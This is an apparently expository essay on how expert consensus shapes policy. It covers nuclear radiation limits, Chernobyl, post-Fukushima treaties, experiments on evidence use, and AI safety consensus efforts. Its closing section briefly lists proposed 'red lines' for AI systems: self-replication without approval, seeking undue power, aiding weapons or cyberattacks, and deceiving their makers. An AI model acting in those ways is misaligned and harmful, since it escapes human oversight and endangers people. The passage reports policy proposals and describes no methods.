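The model is hard to test at very low doses. If 2,000 people each receive 10 mSv, it predicts about one extra cancer death, using the ICRP's estimate for the general population. About 400 of the 2,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, according to a figure the NRC cites, so one more would be impossible to notice. A study would need an enormous number of people to detect the effect, and even a small difference in smoking rates between the exposed and unexposed groups could hide it.

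The NRC published its answer in July 2026. It acknowledged that cells can repair some radiation damage, which complicates the model, but found no scientifically supported alternative that regulators could use. It also cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for American workers. The agency therefore proposed to keep both the model and the limits.

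It also proposed to remove ALARA from its rules, because companies could not tell when they had reduced doses enough. Protective measures would instead become stricter in steps as doses approached the limit. A new procedure would let some workers exceed the annual limit if they stayed within a multi-year limit. Yet in 1991 the agency had relied on ALARA to defend the higher worker limit. The NRC says companies could continue their existing practices. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Texas Public Radio that they would lose the incentive to do so (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026).

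Supporters of looser rules, by contrast, thought the changes were too small. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) accused the agency of pretending to reform and pointed out that the changes would save the industry only $9.53 million a year. It preferred an Idaho National Laboratory report that recommended fixed annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public. The worker limit is the existing American one, and the ICRP abandoned the 5 mSv public limit in the 1980s.

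The scientific consensus did constrain the NRC. Under direct presidential pressure to abandon the model, the agency said it had no evidence for doing so. But the consensus protected the dose limits better than the practices that keep doses below them. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA by July. The NRC's proposal was not yet final in November, when the agency also moved to narrow the work of its own expert committee on reactor safety. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes that rule, under which the committee would lose both its power to recommend new regulations and its right to a reply within 90 days.

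### Two explanations of Chernobyl

Reactor safety has no single number like the dose limit, so experts have had to advise on design, training and management. The IAEA created the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) in 1985 to provide this advice. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test.

Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They admitted that the reactor had serious design flaws, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported at the time, but they strongly emphasized that operators had broken rules. INSAG found this account plausible and did not look for other explanations. In its September report, INSAG warned that the text would probably contain errors because the group had written it quickly and many questions remained open.

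In *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), INSAG corrected important errors in its earlier conclusions after reading two later Soviet investigations. The Soviet delegation had not told it about a defect in the emergency shutdown system. Operators shut the reactor down by lowering rods that absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction, but each rod had graphite attached below it. When a fully raised rod began to drop, the graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons, so power at the bottom of the core briefly rose. The reactor was also unstable, because more steam in the core could increase its power, which then produced more steam. INSAG now thought the shutdown itself had probably made conditions bad enough to destroy the reactor.

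INSAG blamed the operators less in its revised account. The 1986 report had said they broke a rule against running the reactor continuously at low power, but no such rule existed. They did leave too few control rods in the core, but the equipment that calculated the rod margin was about 50 metres from the control panel and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. INSAG still criticised them for improvising changes to the test when they could not reach the planned power level. It now put more weight on the reactor's design and on a Soviet regulator too weak to challenge that design.

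Soviet engineers had seen the rod defect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The main design organisation told other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, then apparently forgot about it. The experts in Vienna reached a consensus without this information. Nearly all their evidence came from the Soviet government, whose reactor had exploded, so adding more experts would not have helped much.

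INSAG's correction also came too late to prompt the first repairs. Soviet engineers knew about the rods independently and had begun to modify the remaining reactors after 1986. INSAG probably had more lasting influence through the term "safety culture", which it coined in its 1986 report for the attitudes and management practices that put safety first. The term entered binding law in 2014, when a Euratom directive required governments to promote a safety culture.

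### The treaties that followed

The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September 1986, governments adopted two conventions. One requires countries to tell others quickly about an accident that could send radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help.

Government negotiators finished drafting these treaties on 15 August, before the Vienna meeting began, so INSAG's report can't have caused them. Earlier expert work was more useful to the negotiators, who could start from the IAEA's 1984 guidelines on emergency assistance and its 1985 guidelines on reporting accidents. Governments had left these guidelines voluntary, but the accident gave them a reason to make such duties binding. Kingdon's theory of policy change predicts roughly this sequence.

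Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. It draws heavily on principles the IAEA had published the year before, and covers matters such as plant siting, emergency planning and the independence of regulators. Countries must report on how they meet these obligations, and the other parties question them at a review meeting every three years. The convention imposes general duties but does not require countries to follow the IAEA's detailed technical standards, and it provides no penalties. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) explains that repeated criticism from other countries is supposed to show a government where it needs to improve.

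A country therefore has considerable room to interpret the convention, which requires governments to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC says it can delete that phrase from American rules and still comply, because its stepped approach has the same purpose. It may be right, but no court or inspector under the convention will decide whether it is.

### Does peer review change practice?

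In 1989 the companies that run reactors set up a parallel system by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They reasoned that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. WANO sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect a plant and tell its managers what to fix. It keeps the results confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the reviews work.

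The best evidence comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the model for WANO, which the American nuclear industry created in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors, a common sign of poor operation, fell from several per reactor each year around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC was also tightening its rules in those years, so the decline can't be attributed to the institute alone.

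The political scientist Joseph Rees uses the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show where the institute's power came from. Its reviewers criticised the plant for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after discovering that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the chief executive soon left. The institute's ratings also affect what companies pay for insurance. Peer pressure worked much better when a regulator could close the plant and an insurer could raise premiums. WANO has members in many countries where its advice has no comparable backing.

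The IAEA sends review teams to plants that invite them. The teams return about eighteen months later and usually find that the plant has fixed most of the problems or made satisfactory progress on them. These results are encouraging, but plants that volunteer for inspection are probably the ones most willing to improve. The agency also measures progress by counting recommendations, which differ greatly in importance.

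Japan had taken part in all of this before an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. In 2007 an IAEA team had advised the Japanese government to clarify the role of its nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government did not make the regulator independent, and in 2010 it reported under the Convention on Nuclear Safety that Japan had ensured the convention's implementation. Hibbs thinks that in hindsight Japan had not met the convention's requirements on regulatory independence and siting. The other parties to the convention could question Japan's report but could not compel it to change anything.

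A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. In 2012 Japan created an independent regulator, which issued much stricter rules the next year. The peer reviewers had identified part of the problem and given sound advice five years earlier, but the government dealt with it only after the disaster.

Critics say the international bodies are also close to industry. WANO belongs to the companies it reviews. The IAEA's statute requires it to expand the use of atomic energy as well as set safety standards, and the ICRP appoints its own members. These arrangements could make the bodies lenient, and the suspicion is hard to dispel because many reviews are confidential. The ICRP's record on worker doses doesn't fit this criticism very well, since it cut the limit by more than half and the industry's supporters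 have complained about its cautious model ever since. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reported that the industry's main association asked regulators on 26 November 2026 to relax the rules on very low doses.

### Binding rules after Fukushima

Two weeks after the tsunami, European leaders called for "stress tests" of every reactor in the European Union. Operators examined how their plants would withstand extreme earthquakes and floods, or a complete loss of power or cooling. National regulators checked the results, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. The European Commission announced the findings in October 2012. No reactor had to close, but 54 of the 145 did not meet current standards for calculating earthquake risk, and 121 needed new or better seismic instruments. The commission put the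 cost of improvements at €10 billion to €25 billion.

Operators made changes, which is level 5 on the scale, though some were slow. The French operator EDF missed its end-of-2018 deadline for installing extra emergency generators at most of its reactors, and the regulator gave it two more years.

In July 2014 the European Union put a safety objective into a binding Euratom directive. The objective resembles one that an association of European regulators had published in November 2010, four months before Fukushima. Here too, experts had prepared a standard that governments made binding after an accident. Designers of new reactors must prevent accidents and avoid large or early releases of radiation if one happens. For existing reactors, governments must require improvements that are "reasonably practicable". The directive also created a joint review of a chosen technical subject every six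 years.

Switzerland tried to add a similar rule to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its proposed amendment, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), said that new plants must be designed to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Most of the trouble came from a further provision that the same objectives would "also be applied to existing plants" when governments decided on improvements.

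The American government feared that the amendment would force older reactors to close, because modern safety features would be impossible or too expensive to add. Hibbs attributes this partly to different electricity markets. European governments had long made owners upgrade old reactors, and the owners, often monopolies, could afford it. American companies faced more competition, and their regulators had favoured cheaper changes they considered effective. Reactor makers also lobbied their governments, each worried that the new language might favour a competitor's design. Dahl reports in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that Russia and Canada also signalled opposition.

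The opponents also made the practical argument that the amendment could take many years to enter into force, because three-quarters of the parties would have to ratify it. A similar 2005 amendment to a convention on protecting nuclear material was still not in force a decade later. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, also warned against having two sets of rules for different countries. These were fair points, but a government that mainly wanted to avoid the costs would have made them too.

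The parties that met in Vienna in February 2015 had agreed to proceed by consensus, so opponents could block the amendment without a vote. The parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Its principles for new reactors are close to the Swiss proposal, and those for old reactors include "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, almost the same words as the European directive. But the declaration is a political commitment, which puts it at level 3. Governments that ignore it can expect questions at the next review meeting, whereas European governments can be taken to court for ignoring the directive.

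Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, told Bloomberg that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved" (*Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*). But in ENSI's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the outcome a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety.

The United States had responded to Fukushima with rules of its own. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling, and to improve the instruments that monitor their spent-fuel pools. Some plants also had to install stronger vents to relieve pressure in an accident. These orders were binding, and the NRC could enforce them. The American government was willing to impose costly rules on its own reactors, but it was unwilling to let a treaty set them.

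## What makes a research consensus politically effective?

Governments disagreed over reactor rules after Fukushima, as they had over climate treaties, even though they were all working from much the same findings. Something besides the findings must therefore explain what they do.

Political scientists and scholars of science policy have proposed several explanations, mostly based on case studies, where nobody can observe what a government would have done without the advice. Experiments can avoid that problem, and researchers have now run a fair number on officials and the public, though only with small decisions at stake.

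### Experts inside the ministry

The political scientist Peter Haas explains influence largely by the institutional positions that experts hold. He uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. A scientific consensus in the ordinary sense needs only the shared beliefs and standards, not the shared values or policy aim.

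Haas's *Introduction* to a 1992 collection of studies begins with officials who face a technical problem and cannot tell where their country's interest lies. They turn to specialists, who explain causes and effects, frame the issue for debate, propose policies and identify points to negotiate. For example, a finance minister may want economic growth but not know whether polluted seawater threatens it, so the specialist who tells him shapes what he thinks his country wants. The same collection includes Adler's account of how arms-control theory reached Moscow.

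Haas's own case was pollution in the Mediterranean. In 1975 the countries around the sea adopted an action plan under UNEP. They included Israel and Egypt, which had been at war less than two years earlier. Many delegates were mainly concerned about oil from ships. Marine scientists believed that sewage, factory waste and farm chemicals from the land did more harm, and in 1980 governments signed a protocol on pollution from land.

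In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas argued that governments complied because the plan had strengthened the experts who then pressed for it at home. UNEP paid for monitoring and gave equipment to laboratories around the sea, including some in poorer countries that distrusted the richer ones. Local scientists could then show their ministers local measurements. Some of these scientists and their allies gained influence in new environment ministries, kept in touch with colleagues abroad, and pushed for compliance and stricter rules. Algeria at first treated pollution control as a luxury for rich countries but later supported it.

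In Haas's account, the agreement came before most of the experts' influence, which fits the two-way picture of science and policy better than the linear one. But a government that has already decided it wants clean beaches, perhaps to attract tourists, will hire ecologists to run the clean-up. The earlier decision would then explain both the ecologists' role and the policy. Haas can answer that in countries such as Algeria, the experts gained influence before the policy changed. That supports his case, but evidence from a handful of countries cannot rule out other causes, and France and Italy also had to obey European Community rules.

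The theory also works best when the experts have no equally eminent opponents with the same access to policymakers. Truman heard from both sides about the hydrogen bomb and rejected the advice of the committee that opposed it.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Experts who want a particular policy give its opponents a reason to doubt them. A second group of scholars therefore studies how an assessment appears to its intended users. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) explains its theory by starting with a simple story and adding people one at a time.

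To be politically effective, scientific advice has to be salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a decision that officials face. It is credible if it seems scientifically sound, which matters when scientists disagree and officials have to choose whom to believe. It is legitimate if the process behind it seems fair, which matters when officials have different interests and each wants to know whether the scientists took their concerns seriously.

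These are perceptions, so two audiences can judge the same work differently. State officials may trust a geological survey because it employs the best geologists in the state and submits its work to peer review, while a farmer may think its staff don't understand the conditions on his land. People who can't judge the science themselves go by signs such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before.

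Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must reach a minimum level of salience, credibility and legitimacy with several audiences at once, and that more of one quality cannot make up for too little of another. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored because it addressed questions that did not interest the parties. The IPCC's problem in its early years was legitimacy, because participants from developing countries complained that the process included too few of their scientists.

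Most of their cases are more modest than the IPCC. In southwest Nebraska, for example, farmers draw water from a huge Great Plains aquifer that is being depleted. Since the 1970s, the manager of a local water district and a county farm adviser have acted as brokers between farmers and scientists. Farmers and state officials choose the questions, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or if people grew wheat instead of corn. Federal scientists build a model of the aquifer and have it peer reviewed, university researchers add the economics, and district technicians measure the wells. The brokers are accountable to both sides, to voters and county committees on one and to state agencies and the university on the other.

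Several districts in Texas had no such brokers. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to regulate pumping, but they lacked a model they could use to convince local people that regulation was worthwhile or to determine which rules would work. They then began to build ties with universities and state agencies.

The other comparison concerns El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. A centre founded in 1994 produces forecasts for Hawaii, Guam and other islands. It meets regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials, and feeds their local rainfall and river data into its models, so the forecasts describe places the users know. In southern Africa, no single organisation connected forecasters with users. An institute in New York tried to do part of this work but struggled as an outsider, and farmers often received forecasts too late or could not interpret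 them.

These comparisons make the theory plausible but test it only weakly, because the cases also differ in other ways. Texas landowners have long had unusually strong legal rights to pump groundwater, which makes the job of districts there harder whatever models they use. The Pacific islands had support from American agencies and American money, while many farmers in southern Africa may have lacked the means to act on even a perfect forecast.

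The most useful part of the theory is its account of trade-offs. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more relevant, but critics may suspect political bias. Scientists who work in isolation avoid that suspicion but may spend years on something nobody needs. Inviting more participants for the sake of fairness can broaden the subject until some of the original audience lose interest. The IPCC's line-by-line approval trades some credibility for governments' commitment. Credibility and relevance can also rise together, as in the Pacific, where local data made the forecasts more believable and more useful.

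Clark, Mitchell and colleagues apply the same framework to global environmental assessments in *Information as Influence*. They argue that rules about who takes part, how the question is framed and what the report covers determine whether an assessment reaches the necessary thresholds. But nobody knows where the thresholds are. Cash and colleagues say the thresholds vary between issues and over time, and admit that they have found no formula for balancing the three qualities. This makes the theory hard to refute, because when governments ignore a report, one can nearly always find an audience that thought it irrelevant, unsound or unfair.

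The framework may also reflect scientists' concerns more than officials'. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on over seventy interviews with policymakers who deal with urban water, and proposes different criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Applicability and timing are close to salience. Credibility is missing from the list, perhaps because officials assume the experts they already use are credible. Urban water officials also rarely face the organised attacks on their science that climate officials do, so they may have less reason to think about credibility.

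### When more science makes things worse

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks that whether good advice helps depends on the dispute, whereas the theories so far assume that it helps if properly delivered. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he argues that science plays a very different role when people share values and uncertainty is low than it does otherwise. In his thought experiment, as described in a review in American Scientist, about fifty people in an auditorium learn that a tornado may be coming. They all want to live, so information about the storm more or less settles what to do. No amount of medical data would settle whether the same people should permit abortion.

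Pielke and Haas seem to contradict each other because they mean different kinds of uncertainty. Haas expects experts to matter most when officials are very unsure what is good for their country, which experts can help with if they agree among themselves. For Pielke, the question is whether the facts point to one course of action, given what people want. An epistemic community has the most influence when officials are unsure, the experts are confident, and few people object to the goal. Mediterranean pollution came fairly close to meeting these conditions.

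*When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) recommends that scientists give policymakers a range of options rather than claim that a problem has only one answer. Pielke (2011) adds that science should not give politicians cover for avoiding hard decisions. His examples are climate change and over-the-counter sales of contraceptives, where he thinks people use science as a proxy for arguments about values.

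Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, goes further, arguing that research can worsen a dispute because it is done well. He begins with the question of who won Florida in the 2000 presidential election, which looks purely technical. The state certified George W. Bush the winner by 537 votes out of almost six million. Officials had left more than 175,000 ballots out of the count because they seemed to show no vote for president, or more than one.

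Sarewitz imagines asking experts to settle the 2000 presidential election in Florida, a problem well suited to them because the right answer was a whole number. Statisticians would estimate how often each kind of voting machine failed, psychologists would study the confusing ballots, and engineers would examine the punch cards. The experts would then have to decide whether to count what voters had meant or only what they had clearly marked, and each choice might favour one candidate. An unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald found that either Bush or Gore could have won, depending on the standard for a valid ballot. The Supreme Court stopped the actual recounts, and the dispute was over in 36 days. Sarewitz says the country broadly accepted the result because it accepted the rules for reaching it. That somewhat overstates the agreement, since many Democrats thought the justices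 had voted for their own party, but the losing side did hand over power.

In his view, environmental disputes have the same structure, but with far more facts to choose from. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". Someone who wants to cut emissions can say that greenhouse gases warm the planet and that warming will bring worse storms. An opponent can answer that storm losses have grown mainly because more people and buildings are in the path of storms, so better land use would do more good. Both can find respectable research to support their case without lying.

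Scientists' training may also partly determine which facts they choose. In the 1990s oceanographers planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, but biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm nor rule out harm. The oceanographers took this as permission to proceed, but the biologists saw it as a warning. Sarewitz finds a similar division over a 2001 paper in *Nature*, which reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A plant geneticist called the work worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studies how genes spread acknowledged the flaws but thought that half of the paper was well supported and important.

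Sarewitz also thinks that uncertainty often results from controversy. When a lot of money or power depends on a finding, more institutions examine it and find new reasons for doubt. As research went on, scientists became less sure how the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would behave. President Bush approved the site in 2002 anyway, which Sarewitz attributes to Republican control of national politics. The political settlement did not last either. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010.

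One of Sarewitz's climate examples later provided a small test of his argument. In 2004, satellites seemed to show the lower atmosphere warming more slowly than ground thermometers did, and sceptics emphasised the difference. Sarewitz predicted that explaining it would not really solve anything. Within about two years researchers had largely explained it, mostly by correcting errors in the satellite and balloon records, but American politicians remained as divided over climate change as before.

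The argument's weakness is its choice of cases. Sarewitz and Pielke study ongoing disputes, which tends to leave out questions that research has settled, such as whether CFCs destroy ozone. Sarewitz accepts that the Montreal Protocol is the most obvious candidate for a success of science, but says that science, diplomacy and technology happened to be moving in the same direction. That is fair, but the talks could not have begun without the chemical research. His advice to settle values first assumes that people already know what to worry about.

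### What mayors and city departments do with evidence

Experiments can test parts of these theories, such as the claim that officials use evidence when it reaches them and is relevant to their work. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, local politicians could pay to learn the results of studies on programmes for young children, and many did. They valued large studies more than small ones and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings.

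Another experiment, on about 1,800 municipalities, measured whether local governments acted on research. The researchers invited the mayors of randomly chosen municipalities to a short session on reminder letters to taxpayers. Studies elsewhere had shown that these letters cost very little and persuade more people to pay on time. Between one and two years later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they sent reminders. Among municipalities whose mayors attended, the session raised the chance of sending them by an estimated 10 percentage points, or about a third. Well over half of the invited mayors did not attend, so the average effect of an invitation was much smaller.

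Because the municipalities were chosen at random, this is far better evidence of causation than any of the case studies. It shows that research can change what a government does, which is level 5 on the scale of policy effect, without a treaty, scandal or disaster. Some mayors may have responded more to hearing of the idea than to the research behind it. Most of the municipalities still didn't adopt the policy, even though their mayors had heard a convincing case that it was a nearly free way to collect more money.

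DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied governments that should have been even easier to convince. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials with a specialist team, testing changes to the letters and messages they sent to residents. The cities had chosen the questions and seen the results first-hand, so the findings should have been salient, credible and legitimate by the theory of Cash and his colleagues. The cities later used the new wording in 27 percent of cases.

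The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes cities kept. Whether a city had already been sending the message before the trial was a better predictor. Cities kept the tested version about 67 percent of the time when the message already existed, but only about 12 percent of the time when the trial had required a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. When a department improves a bill it already sends every month, the improved version keeps going out unless someone changes it back. A new letter goes out again only if someone remembers it, pays for it and schedules it for the next year.

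Cities were not randomly assigned to old or new messages, so other differences between the two kinds of trial, including the slightly higher cost of a new mailing, may explain part of the gap. But the gap is very large, and it fits the record of Britain's Climate Change Act, the Euratom Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which each require someone to respond to a new finding, even if only to reject it.

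Tax reminders and city mailings resemble Pielke's tornado case, because hardly anyone opposes them. A Danish experiment, *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019), was closer to his other case. It asked 954 local politicians to interpret figures on how well different services performed. When the figures concerned an ideological question, such as whether public or private providers do better, politicians were more likely to misread results that went against their views. Giving them more evidence increased the effect of their existing attitudes on their answers, although the researchers had expected it to correct the misreading.

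This result is very direct evidence for the Pielke-Sarewitz view, but it comes from a survey in which the politicians had no staff to help them, no budget at stake and no opponent to point out mistakes. A council that would bear the consequences of a bad contract may read the numbers more carefully.

### Telling the public that experts agree

A consensus might also reach governments through voters. According to the gateway belief model, learning that scientists agree makes people more convinced that the problem is real and more worried about it, which in turn leads them to support action. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) told some of 1,104 Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Their estimate of scientific agreement rose by almost 13 points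 on a scale of 0 to 100. Using a statistical model of the whole chain, the researchers concluded that this rise also increased support for action.

In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion*, Kahan (2017), a law professor who studies how people judge risks, objected to that last step. He reanalysed the data, directly comparing people who had seen the message with those who had not, and found no significant difference in their belief in climate change or their support for action. People who think scientists agree do tend to favour action, as the model showed, but they may believe in the consensus because they already favoured action.

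Kahan had earlier evidence for this reversed explanation. In 2011 he and two colleagues showed about 1,500 Americans short biographies of invented scientists with excellent credentials. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist a real expert when he held the position common among people who shared their values. Someone who judges experts this way can hear about a consensus and conclude that its organisers did not consult real experts.

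Van der Linden and his colleagues repeated their study in 2019 with 6,301 Americans. The message again greatly changed what people thought scientists believed. The researchers also found small related changes in people's own beliefs and worry, which predicted support for action. By then, the dispute was partly about how to count a weak indirect effect.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) measured each link separately in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They randomly assigned 10,527 people to read a message about the 97 percent agreement, a longer message adding that 88 percent of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, or neither. The table gives the effect of the shorter message in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

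| Outcome | Effect of the 97 percent message |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief in climate change (several questions) | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05, not clearly different from zero |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

An effect of 0.47 would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 68th percentile, and an effect of 0.10 would move them to the 54th. The longer message did no better than the short one. But the messages did not provoke a backlash, and they worked better on people with right-leaning views and on people who trusted climate scientists less. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of Kahan, that such people would reject the message.

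The samples came from online volunteers rather than a cross-section of each country, but the pattern is probably sound. A 2022 review led by Aart van Stekelenburg covered 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. It found that telling people about a scientific consensus changed their view of what scientists think (an effect size of 0.55) but changed their own factual beliefs only a little (0.12).

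In one case the change was enough to affect behaviour. *Communicating doctors' consensus has persistent effects on COVID-19 vaccination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) found that 90 percent of Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, while the most common guess among the public was 50 percent. The researchers told a random subset of their 2,101 participants the true figure. Over the next nine months, vaccination in that group was about four percentage points higher than in the rest. However, people can get a vaccine free and for their own benefit, whereas supporting a carbon tax means agreeing to pay more for a benefit mostly shared with strangers.

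No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether telling people how far experts agree about AI risk changes their support for policy. The closest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Reading that AI could be a catastrophic threat made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but they still worried more about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. These experiments tested the effect of frightening stories, which may differ considerably from the effect of learning that most experts agree.

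### From reminder letters to costly rules

None of these experiments involved a measure that a powerful industry wanted to stop. A mayor who sends tax reminders collects more revenue and annoys few people. A government that restricts a strategic industry imposes large costs on firms that can hire lobbyists, and it may give a rival country an advantage. In return, it reduces the risk of a harm that voters may never notice it prevented. Researchers can't randomly assign such restrictions to countries, and even if they could, there would be too few countries for a reliable result.

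It isn't clear in which direction this misleads. Officials who leave cheap, proven improvements unused in nearly three cases out of four seem unlikely to adopt expensive, uncertain ones more often. But the experiments test a single letter, meeting or paragraph, while an international assessment may occupy a ministry's staff for years. A survey taken ten minutes after someone reads a message would miss a slow effect such as the one Ripert described among the officials who negotiated the climate convention.

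Theory and evidence together support the following conditions for a consensus to influence policy:

- Strong: the people who decide already share the goal, and expect to gain more from the measure than it costs them. Pielke and Sarewitz predict this, the contrast between the ozone and climate treaties fits it, and the Danish politicians show what happens to evidence without it.
- Strong for cheap and uncontested measures, untested for others: the findings reach officials who have the power to act on them. This is the Brazilian result, and the only condition that a randomised experiment has tied to a change in policy.
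- Moderate: a law or routine already requires someone to respond to the advice. The gap between American cities' old and new messages is large, and several treaties and statutes point the same way, but nobody has tested this with random assignment.
- Moderate: the main audiences find the assessment relevant, sound and fair. Many case studies support this, though researchers usually judged these qualities after they knew how the story ended.
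- Weak: experts who agree on a policy hold positions inside government. The Mediterranean case is suggestive, but governments that want the policy are also the ones likely to appoint such experts.
- Weak: the public knows that experts agree. Messages correct people's view of the experts, barely change their own beliefs, and have shown no direct effect on support for climate action across 27 countries.

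## What do AI safety researchers agree on, and how was agreement reached?

Climate campaigners can say that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI risk, partly because researchers have never settled on a single claim to accept or reject. Instead, since 2023, groups of a few dozen to about a hundred researchers have written joint documents. Agreement within such a group means more if its members started out disagreeing, so it matters who chose them and who could change the text.

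### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park, governments asked Yoshua Bengio to chair a report inspired by the IPCC, as he explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. His team works much faster than the IPCC. It published an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025, two short updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

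More than thirty people write the report, and specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to experts nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers and outside organisations, which in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept. Bengio and colleagues state that the nominees gave only technical feedback. They add that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any writer, adviser or supporting government, so, strictly speaking, none of them has to agree with all of it.

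The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes the rules its writers followed. They had to work towards consensus and explain where and why experts in the wider field disagreed, and they could note any dissent that remained. These rules make consensus easier to reach than it sounds because, for example, two economists with opposite expectations of AI can both approve a statement that economists disagree.

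The 2026 edition of the best-known consensus document on AI safety dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly because the UN panel would cover them. It deals mainly with what it calls "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems, because scientists understand these least and a careful review of them is most useful.

The 2026 advisory panel had nominees from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States.

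### Research priorities, red lines and open letters

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers from eleven countries, including people from leading American and Chinese universities and from the main AI companies. The organisers circulated a draft, revised it after comments, and published it in May as the Singapore Consensus.

The Singapore Consensus sorts safety research into three areas: risk assessment, which measures whether a system is dangerous; development, which aims to build systems that do what their designers intend; and control, which involves monitoring a system after its release and stopping it if necessary. The researchers looked for work on which rivals could cooperate, such as better tests for dangerous abilities, because a company gives up little by sharing them. A new edition followed, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global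 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller, and closer in style to the Pugwash conferences. They brought together senior scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park in England in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. These scientists do recommend policy. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking undue power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving its makers about whether it could do any of these. In Shanghai they asked governments to agree on red lines that they could verify. The organisers invite people who already take these dangers seriously, so the statements show that some scientists in both China and the United States are concerned, but not how common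 that concern is in either country.

Public calls to act require even less agreement. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An open letter in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. A list of signatures shows that many qualified people are worried, but it omits those who read the text and declined to sign.

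### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for forty members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. They report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may publish shorter briefs in between. Military uses are outside their mandate. The resolution also set up a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings.

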